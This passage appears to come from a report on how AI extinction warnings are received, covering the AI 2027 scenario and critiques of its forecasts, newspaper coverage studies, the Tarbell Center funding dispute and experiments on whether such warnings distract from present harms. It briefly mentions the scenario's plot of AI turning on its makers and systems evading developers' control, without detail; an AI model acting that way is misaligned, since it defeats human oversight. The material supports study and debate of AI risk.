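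The most powerful known reader was the American vice president, JD Vance. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #117*, praised him for thinking seriously about the subject. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, which quotes the interview, is much more critical. It argues that people have generally taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. A defender of the scenario replied that it was remarkable for a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable at all.

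The plot helps to explain why both have a point. "AI 2027" makes the race with China the reason that the committee ignores the danger. A reader who accepts that part of the story but doubts that AI will turn on its makers will conclude that America should hurry and guard its secrets better. Vance had clearly taken the first of the five steps from a warning to a policy. His answer to Douthat suggests some progress on the second, but he made no commitment to act.

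Some Chinese coverage of AI 2027 left out important parts of the scenario. Within about a day of the release, Sina Finance and The Paper, two widely read outlets, carried an article whose timeline omitted every event involving China. It is not publicly known whether the writer, an editor or an official removed them. The report's website remained open to Chinese readers, so the writer or editor may have cut them out of caution. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had about 155,000 views, and many contributors complained that the authors were biased against China. One blogger described the theft and the arms race under a headline that called the report science fiction, but the post had only 24 views two weeks later. Another blogger covered the Chinese plot at length but left out the slowdown ending, so his readers saw a version in which disaster looks inevitable.

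### Errors in the timeline model

The most technical criticism concerned AI 2027's forecast of when AI would write code better than the best human programmers. One of the forecast's two models extended a trend in "time horizons", the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, it grows exponentially. AI 2027 gave considerable weight to faster growth, in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last.

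If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, wherever it started. Peter Johnson, who pointed out this problem online, said that even "a sloth with an abacus" would become human-level AI within a few years. A system that begins with 15-minute tasks reaches 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, in 37 months. One that begins with one-second tasks, 900 times shorter, needs only about eight months more.

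The authors admitted that they had built this part of the model quickly. They said they meant the curve to describe only recent AI systems, and that they had relied more on their other model, which estimates the gaps between doing well on tests and doing real work. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a much longer critique of both models. It showed, among other things, that a graph the authors had circulated on social media did not match a typical run of their own model. The authors apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and corrected the model. By July Lifland had moved his own forecast for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of those corrections. He accepted some of titotal's points but rejected the claim that the whole exercise had little value.

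The errors damaged the story less than they might have, because its date had not come from the model. According to Lifland, the team picked 2027 early on, when it was Kokotajlo's estimate, and moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The timeline forecast came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. But this is also a reason to think less of the report's graphs and appendices, which make the date look more like the result of a calculation than it was.

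Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, questioned the scenario's account of what happens after AI learns to code. AI 2027 estimated that people without AI's help would need about a hundred years to get from there to superintelligence, and its story fits this into about one. Newman invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI makes 95% of research almost instantaneous but the other 5% still goes at human speed, research as a whole goes at most 20 times faster. Its authors endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI is better than the best humans at every research task, no task has to go at human speed, and the remaining limit is computing power for experiments. The disagreement is then about how much more a brilliant researcher can learn from the same number of chips. Greenblatt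 thought a gain of more than a hundredfold was possible, but that extrapolates well beyond any human researcher.

### Hidden choices and mixed motives

Jessica Dai, a machine-learning researcher, and Saffron Huang, who has worked on giving the public a say over AI, objected that the scenario obscures human choices. Its one obvious decision, the committee's vote, comes after OpenBrain has automated most of its research. Before that, investors pay for the data centres, executives decide to keep their best models secret, and the president declines to take over the company. Forecasters treat such decisions as things to predict, but some of the people who will make them read forecasts, and an executive who expects a rival to have superintelligence in 2027 has a reason to speed up. The second ending only partly answers this objection, because the first two and a half years are the same in both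 versions.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticised AI 2027 for mixing forecasting with advocacy. An advocate needs the result to alarm people, while a forecaster should not care whether it does. The authors denied making any recommendation but also wrote that they hoped to help "steer toward positive futures". There is no sign that they shaded their numbers for effect, and their willingness to publish later dates is evidence against it. But Recht's objection does not depend on bad faith, because people who already believe that AI could kill everyone will find some plots more natural to write than others.

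The group has since separated its forecasts from its proposals, so a reader can reject one without rejecting the other, though the same people still write both. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote that he considers it a proposal and not a prediction. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project blog's list of posts.

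Marcus objected to the presentation more than to the motives. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he praised the report as fiction but complained that it was "crafted to look like science", with clickable graphs and many citations. He also considered it free marketing for the AI companies, his usual complaint about such warnings.

### The title and the moving date

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach the level of the best human experts. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Many readers, however, took the year in the title to be the prediction.

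A rival scenario by a writer named Yitzi helps show why the median and the most likely year differ. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay AI into the next decade. The AI 2027 team replied that if each of these has a 30% chance of happening, the most likely story contains none of them. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The possibility of such delays pushes the median later without changing the most likely year much. The title doesn't convey this distinction, and Lifland later agreed that it had drawn more attention to the date than he had expected.

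The forecasts have since moved both earlier and later. The medians below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), except for the last row, which applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
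| January 2024 (work on the first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

News outlets covered the move to later dates. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a leading doomsayer who was having second thoughts. *The Independent*'s *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. It also quoted Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who did not share the group's timeline but thought it had started important discussions.

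The authors complained that several of these articles had compared the old modal year with a different kind of number from their new model, which made the change look bigger. Some had also attributed Lifland's settings in that model to Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently and its website showed Lifland's settings by default. It changed the default and added a note about the date to the scenario's introduction.

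Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the revision proved American policy rested on a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having believed the original date, and said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that human-level AI would probably not arrive this decade. That was a fair reading of Kokotajlo's median at the end of 2025, but by April 2026 AI coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo's median had returned to 2029. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

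### How the authors graded themselves

Because the scenario contains dated numbers, the AI Futures Project could later grade its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put real progress at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard test of software repair would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the non-numerical predictions, such as the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents, seemed to be on schedule.

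Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of that increase may come from their removal of the old test-score predictions, which included a software test on which real progress had lagged. They openly called the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", a miss, because Beijing did not appear to have merged its AI projects. The story also gave OpenBrain too large a lead over its American rivals, at three to nine months, when the February grading put the real gap at no more than two. Max Harms had questioned both assumptions within weeks of the scenario's publication.

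AI 2027 made its biggest error in predicting how much the public would care about AI. It forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, but the survey measure had not risen as much as even this modest forecast implied. Its authors suspected that they had chosen a poor measure. They may be right, but some scepticism is warranted when forecasters blame the measure for a failed prediction.

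### Citrini's scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. It describes an economic crisis in which nobody dies. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies with falling sales buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs. AI agents that shop for people also bypass delivery apps and avoid card fees. By the memo's date, unemployment is above 10% and American shares have lost more than a third of their value. Citrini said the memo was a scenario, not a prediction, much as the AI Futures Project had said of its own work.

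American share prices fell the next day, but the memo was not the only possible cause. President Trump had announced new tariffs over the weekend, and IBM's especially steep fall followed an announcement by Anthropic that its AI could modernise the old software on which many of IBM's customers rely. Timing alone is weak evidence, since *AI 2027* itself came out one day after Trump's much larger tariff announcement of April 2025, during a far worse market rout that nobody attributes to the scenario. There is better evidence that the Citrini memo contributed, because DoorDash and American Express, which both fare badly in the memo, fell much more than the market as a whole, and tariffs do not explain that very well.

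The reaction to Citrini's memo therefore shows one sign of panic, because the warning itself caused some companies' share prices to fall sharply. Some investors may have sold because the argument changed their minds about a company's future, but the speed of the fall looks more like fright than analysis, since the memo was speculative and contained no new facts about DoorDash. The memo also prompted discussion. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, pointed out in a rebuttal that job advertisements for software engineers were rising, and several economists disputed the idea that an economy could produce more and more while its people bought less and less.

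The case for calling *AI 2027* a conversation is stronger. Critics engaged with particular claims, and the authors changed their model when the critics were right. Some sceptics also said in advance what would count against them. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the authors' milestone for superhuman coding by the end of 2028, and Jan Kulveit agreed to pay $800 if the scenario proves as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Members of the AI Futures Project also wrote an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor for *Asterisk* magazine on what the project had in common with the rival view of AI as a normal technology. The project listed the essay in November 2025.

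*AI 2027* started a narrower conversation than its authors had wanted. Lifland was disappointed by the rival scenarios, despite the prizes, and most of the detailed criticism came from people who already wrote about AI. The signs of panic are weak. No legislature rushed through a bill because of the report, and eWeek's concern that dramatic dates encourage fatalism or a faster race remains mostly hypothetical. *AI 2027* may have caused less panic than the Citrini memo partly because its readers had fewer ways to respond. A trader who believed the memo on Sunday could sell DoorDash shares on Monday morning, while someone convinced by *AI 2027* that the world might end in 2030 had no obvious way to act on it.

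## How newspapers report AI risk

Extinction is a small part of what newspapers publish about AI, although the 2023 warnings and *AI 2027* made headlines. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 that described some harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk. That is about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of the whole sample.

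News outlets cover AI often. Felix Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that about 10% of stories published by more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026 mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. Campaigners therefore have to get existential risk noticed among many other stories about AI, rather than persuade editors that AI is news.

### How the researchers counted extinction

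Allaham and colleagues started from a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies. The list had no category for existential risk, so they added one covering human extinction, loss of control, and AI whose goals conflict with people's. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories.

About half of the harm-reporting articles (50.6%) dealt with harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% with law and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Only 1.86% mentioned environmental damage. On a test sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's score averaged 0.60 across the categories, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The researchers kept only the categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases. The 7% figure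 for extinction is therefore a rough estimate, but extinction would still be a minority subject if the true figure were twice as high.

These numbers count against the objection that talk of extinction crowds out the harms AI already does, since those harms fill most of the coverage. Environmental damage got only about a quarter as much attention as extinction, but nothing in the data suggests that it would have got more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

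### Six countries compared

The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* covers fewer countries in more detail. Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of world news, for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "driverless car". After removing press releases and news aggregators, they had 178,172 links to articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Paywalls and dead links stopped them from downloading most of these, which left 31,252 articles.

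GPT-4o analysed the articles in three passes. It first picked out those that described any effect of AI on people or society, then summarised each negative effect in a sentence. Finally, it put each summary into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The researchers checked the last pass against 300 summaries they had sorted themselves, and the model scored 0.90, much better than in the 27-country study.

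The table gives the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article can count in several rows.

| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious use | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
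| AI system safety and failures | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

The differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security. The researchers suggest that South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic harm may reflect the importance of social justice there. But 148 of the 206 South African articles came from a single outlet, the *Daily Maverick*, and 190 of the 266 Israeli ones came from the *Jerusalem Post*. The widest gap in the table, 45% against 25%, may therefore reflect differences between these two newspapers as much as differences between the two countries.

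Extinction falls under "AI system safety and failures", a category that also includes chatbots that make mistakes and programs whose decisions nobody can explain. Across the six countries, 2,366 articles mentioned something in this category. Even if all of them had been about extinction, they would make up only 8% of the AI articles the team downloaded.

### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets by politics, using bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43% of their harm-reporting articles, against 36% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets also mentioned discrimination and toxic content more often (36% against 25%), but socioeconomic and environmental harm less often (26% against 37%). In left-leaning outlets, the shares for malicious use and for socioeconomic and environmental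 harm differed by only half a percentage point.

Articles in the same category could be about very different things. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a heavily pregnant woman after a facial recognition program wrongly matched her to a carjacker. The two sides would probably want opposite remedies, even though a combined count of these stories would make them appear to share a concern.

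The two sides also differed on AI safety. In the examples the researchers quote, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems with weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about mass harm and the end of humanity. Similarly, the 27-country study found existential risk in 9.1% of articles that reported harm from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. These findings seem inconsistent with the later accusation that concern about extinction is a left-wing cause.

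The American right-leaning sample has only about 460 articles, and more than 90% of them came from five sites. About a quarter came from NewsBusters, which aims to expose liberal bias in the media. That probably explains part of the high figure for discrimination, and it makes the sample a poor guide to what most conservatives read or watch.

### From product news to caution

Before chatbots became popular, British coverage of AI was mostly about companies and their products. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 study of six mainstream outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry announcements, initiatives or products, including running shoes and sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many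 as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

Later research at first found similar results. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in the established press, and a review of 30 studies that mostly found favourable coverage with an economic slant. Most of that work predates the boom in chatbots.

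More recent studies are less uniform. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The tone was already generally cautious, and the articles said more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. The choice of sources may not have caused this difference, because a reporter covering a product launch is likely both to quote the company and to write something upbeat.

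North American news organisations cover AI more negatively than those elsewhere, but less negatively than they cover other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the lesson conveyed by each of 8,924 English-language articles on AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The lessons in North American articles were more often about scepticism, risk and greed, and less often about progress and cooperation. A North American article on AI had an estimated 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions and 41% for North American news on other subjects.

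Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles included a cautionary lesson more often than articles from other regions. The gap was 15 percentage points, but it fell to 5 after they adjusted for how negative each article was. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article about a frightening AI system is negative partly because of the AI. The comparison with other news is more convincing, and it gives little support to the idea that American journalists have singled out AI for alarming coverage.

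The tone of coverage also depends on an article's topic. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) hand-coded 498 Danish articles about AI in companies and rated 47% positive and 32% neutral. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks press reports of AI incidents, or cases of actual harm. It notes that these reports seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI coverage.

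Coverage that makes AI seem inevitable may be a bigger obstacle for campaigners than cheerful coverage, because it discourages readers from demanding anything. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and tended to present its arrival as unavoidable, though they left its consequences open. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, argues that this served the big technology companies.

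### What article counts cannot show

These studies are content analyses, which record what outlets published, so they do not show whether people read the coverage, believed it or remembered it. Measuring its effect on readers would take an experiment. Vicsek and colleagues note that people seldom simply adopt the frame of a news story, and that what they take from it depends on their education, values and experience of the subject.

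Counting articles also gives each one the same weight. *Time*'s 2023 cover about the end of humanity counts as much as a business story that mentions extinction in its last paragraph. This may be why the figures are low while critics complain of an "AI panic" in the press, a phrase used by the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whom Nielsen cites. She objects to how prominently journalists place claims about extinction, which can be on the front page even if few articles mention them. The samples also leave out television, podcasts and online video.

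Most of the articles are also old. The samples in the two studies by Allaham's team and in Piper and Pearman's study end in the autumn of 2024, before *AI 2027* was published and about two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became a news story.

### Why the press both amplifies and dismisses warnings

A newsroom can exaggerate a warning about AI one week and dismiss it the next without changing its reporting practices, partly because of whom its reporters interview. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. People from civil society groups made up 3.5% of the people mentioned. She also found that the newspaper called industry figures "AI experts" but described a Berkeley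 professor as an "outside expert", and that it usually presented people from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians.

Reporters may have come to rely more on executives as the term "AI" became fashionable. According to *AI hype in journalism*, a set of notes on a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, reporters writing about automation used to quote government officials but turned to technology executives once "AI" became the usual label.

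Because newspapers routinely report what AI executives say, executives' warnings of extinction, such as those in 2023, reach a large audience. But reporters who distrust company claims can dismiss these warnings as marketing. In *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an employee of the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that trains AI reporters, complained that many outlets treat all talk of human-level AI as marketing. After a reader objected, the employee conceded that the suspicion was "not baseless", but maintained that most articles either embrace the companies' claims or doubt everything.

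A reporter can repeat a claim about AI risk after one phone call, and can question the speaker's motives without knowing anything about AI. Working out whether a system could evade its developers' control takes much longer, and few journalists have the time. CNTI's *Integrating Emerging Technology in Newsrooms Must Preserve Journalistic Agency* draws on interviews with more than 70 journalism professionals, who described shrinking newsrooms, wider beats and faster publication. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study had already pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting.

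Shakeel Hashim, who also works at Tarbell, estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide were covering AI full-time in early 2025, and another 100 or so part-time. The estimate seems low, and Tarbell has an interest in showing that there are too few AI journalists. But if about one story in ten mentions AI, generalists must be writing most of those stories.

Journalists also look for conflict. Barakat found that the *Times*'s coverage had heroes and villains, and set Anthropic against OpenAI, the United States against China, and humans against machines. An extinction warning suits this kind of story because it supplies a villain and very high stakes. Journalists then need someone to oppose the warning, and a person who calls the whole idea nonsense makes a better story than one who puts the chance of extinction at 2%. Readers are therefore likely to see the extremes of expert opinion more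 often than the middle.

Headlines sharpen the contrast between AI's promise and its dangers, since they have room for a claim but seldom for its conditions. Early research on British headlines about generative AI, cited by Nielsen, found that they swung between presenting the technology as a solution to society's problems and warning of imminent danger. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so a careful article can appear under an alarming one.

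### The dispute over the Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, helps address the shortage of specialists by training early-career reporters and paying them to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. The 2025 fellowship included a $50,000 stipend and a nine-month placement. Tarbell also gives grants for individual articles and runs the publication *Transformer*.

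Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists among the center's funders Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the Future of Life Institute, and ACX Grants, a programme run by Scott Alexander. These funding sources are a problem because the center's fellows may have to report on the people who help pay their salaries.

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in it, helped fund Tarbell. According to Tani, the company was frustrated by the story's funding, not its reporting. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

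Conservative outlets made a broader charge. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused donors who are sceptical of AI of paying to place reporters in major newsrooms, where they amplify the donors' concerns. The Dossier's much more hostile *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* took its title from the average grant per story and called Tarbell an influence operation. Its one good argument is that choosing whose reporting to fund is a form of editorial power, even if no donor sees a draft. The commentator Stephen Downes made the same point about the choice of fellows.

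Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. For grants, an independent panel scores the applications, donors are not involved, staff do not see stories before publication, and each funded article carries a disclosure. However, The Dossier points out that Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings.

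People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows work under each newsroom's own editors, but would not discuss the matter on the record. An executive at another partner outlet thought OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have been examining itself. Tani's own employer, Semafor, had taken a fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters whose funders have a point of view on the subject.

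OpenAI pays for journalism too. In January 2025 it agreed to fund four local newsrooms for Axios, and by then it had ties with 19 publishers and news organisations, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported a further $5 million in cash and $3 million in technology credits for the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. An outlet that depends on a company's money has a reason to cover that company less critically, although these payments, unlike Tarbell's, don't fund reporters to cover AI.

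The critics are right about selection. Tarbell's firewall doesn't address their objection, because it protects the work only after Tarbell has chosen who will do it. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would show whether the choice affects coverage. The claim that Tarbell explains why the press treats AI as a threat is much weaker, because *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* were already cautious in 2021, before Tarbell existed. Readers should have known about the Future of Life Institute's money on the day the NBC story appeared, without OpenAI having to ask.

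## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to readers

Few researchers have run experiments on how extinction warnings affect readers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that about one in eight used a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly vary what people see before they answer. Hardly any of the 251 dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The experiments on extinction warnings mostly address two criticisms: that the warnings make people neglect the harms AI already does, and that they don't make anyone act.

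### The distraction objection

The objection that extinction warnings are a distraction became common in the summer of 2023, after the pause letter and the 22-word statement. *Nature*'s editors called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later agreed that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

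The objection depends on four claims:

1. Attention is limited. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that they take cues from one another about what matters.
2. Extinction warnings use up a good deal of that attention.
3. The attention would otherwise have gone to AI's existing harms, and not to football or tax policy. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in software, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.
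4. The existing harms deserve the attention more. Deborah Raji described them as tractable problems that people could start working on at once.

Many critics add that it suits technology companies when extinction warnings distract from nearer problems. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned that speculative predictions could crowd out those problems, so at least one large company saw an advantage in raising this objection.

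The claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms is the easiest to doubt. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone could become more suspicious of AI in general, including the software that screens job applications.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection that extinction warnings distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

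One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no figure.

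| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
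| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms stayed high. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. On average, participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which suggests that some of them weren't picturing the end of humanity when they rated existential harms.

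The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which had a p-value of 0.051 after the correction, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June survey found a slight change in the other direction. But the June participants were all American, while half of those in May were British, so an effect among British participants remains possible. The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction but do not rule out a small amount.

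The experiments also leave most of the objection untested. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately afterwards, but someone who sees an extinction story every week for three years might tire of the subject, or of AI risk altogether. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while editors, funders and legislators have to choose between them. A front page has room for one lead story, a foundation can spend a grant only once, and an afternoon hearing on rogue AI takes up time that could have gone to biased mortgage software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

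### Whether present harms lost attention after 2023

People working on AI's present harms mostly gained funding and public interest after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings had crowded out those harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

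Policymakers also continued to address harms other than extinction. President Biden's order covered discrimination, jobs and privacy, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Newspapers kept writing far more about social and legal harms than about extinction.

The summit at Bletchley Park fits the objection better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said existing national and international bodies were best placed to deal with the other harms. This division is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it meant that the year's most prominent AI meeting spent most of its discussion of risk on possible catastrophe.

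ChatGPT increased interest in all AI topics, so funding for research on bias might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings, though nobody can measure this. Still, Arvind Narayanan, who remains sceptical of extinction claims, said after Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had considered both individual opinions and the coalitions that lobby on AI, and thought the two camps had often benefited from each other even though they were unwilling to work together.

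### A survey at a Harvard book talk

Five headlines convey little of the argument. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a fuller version from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. He spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

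*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same anonymous questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

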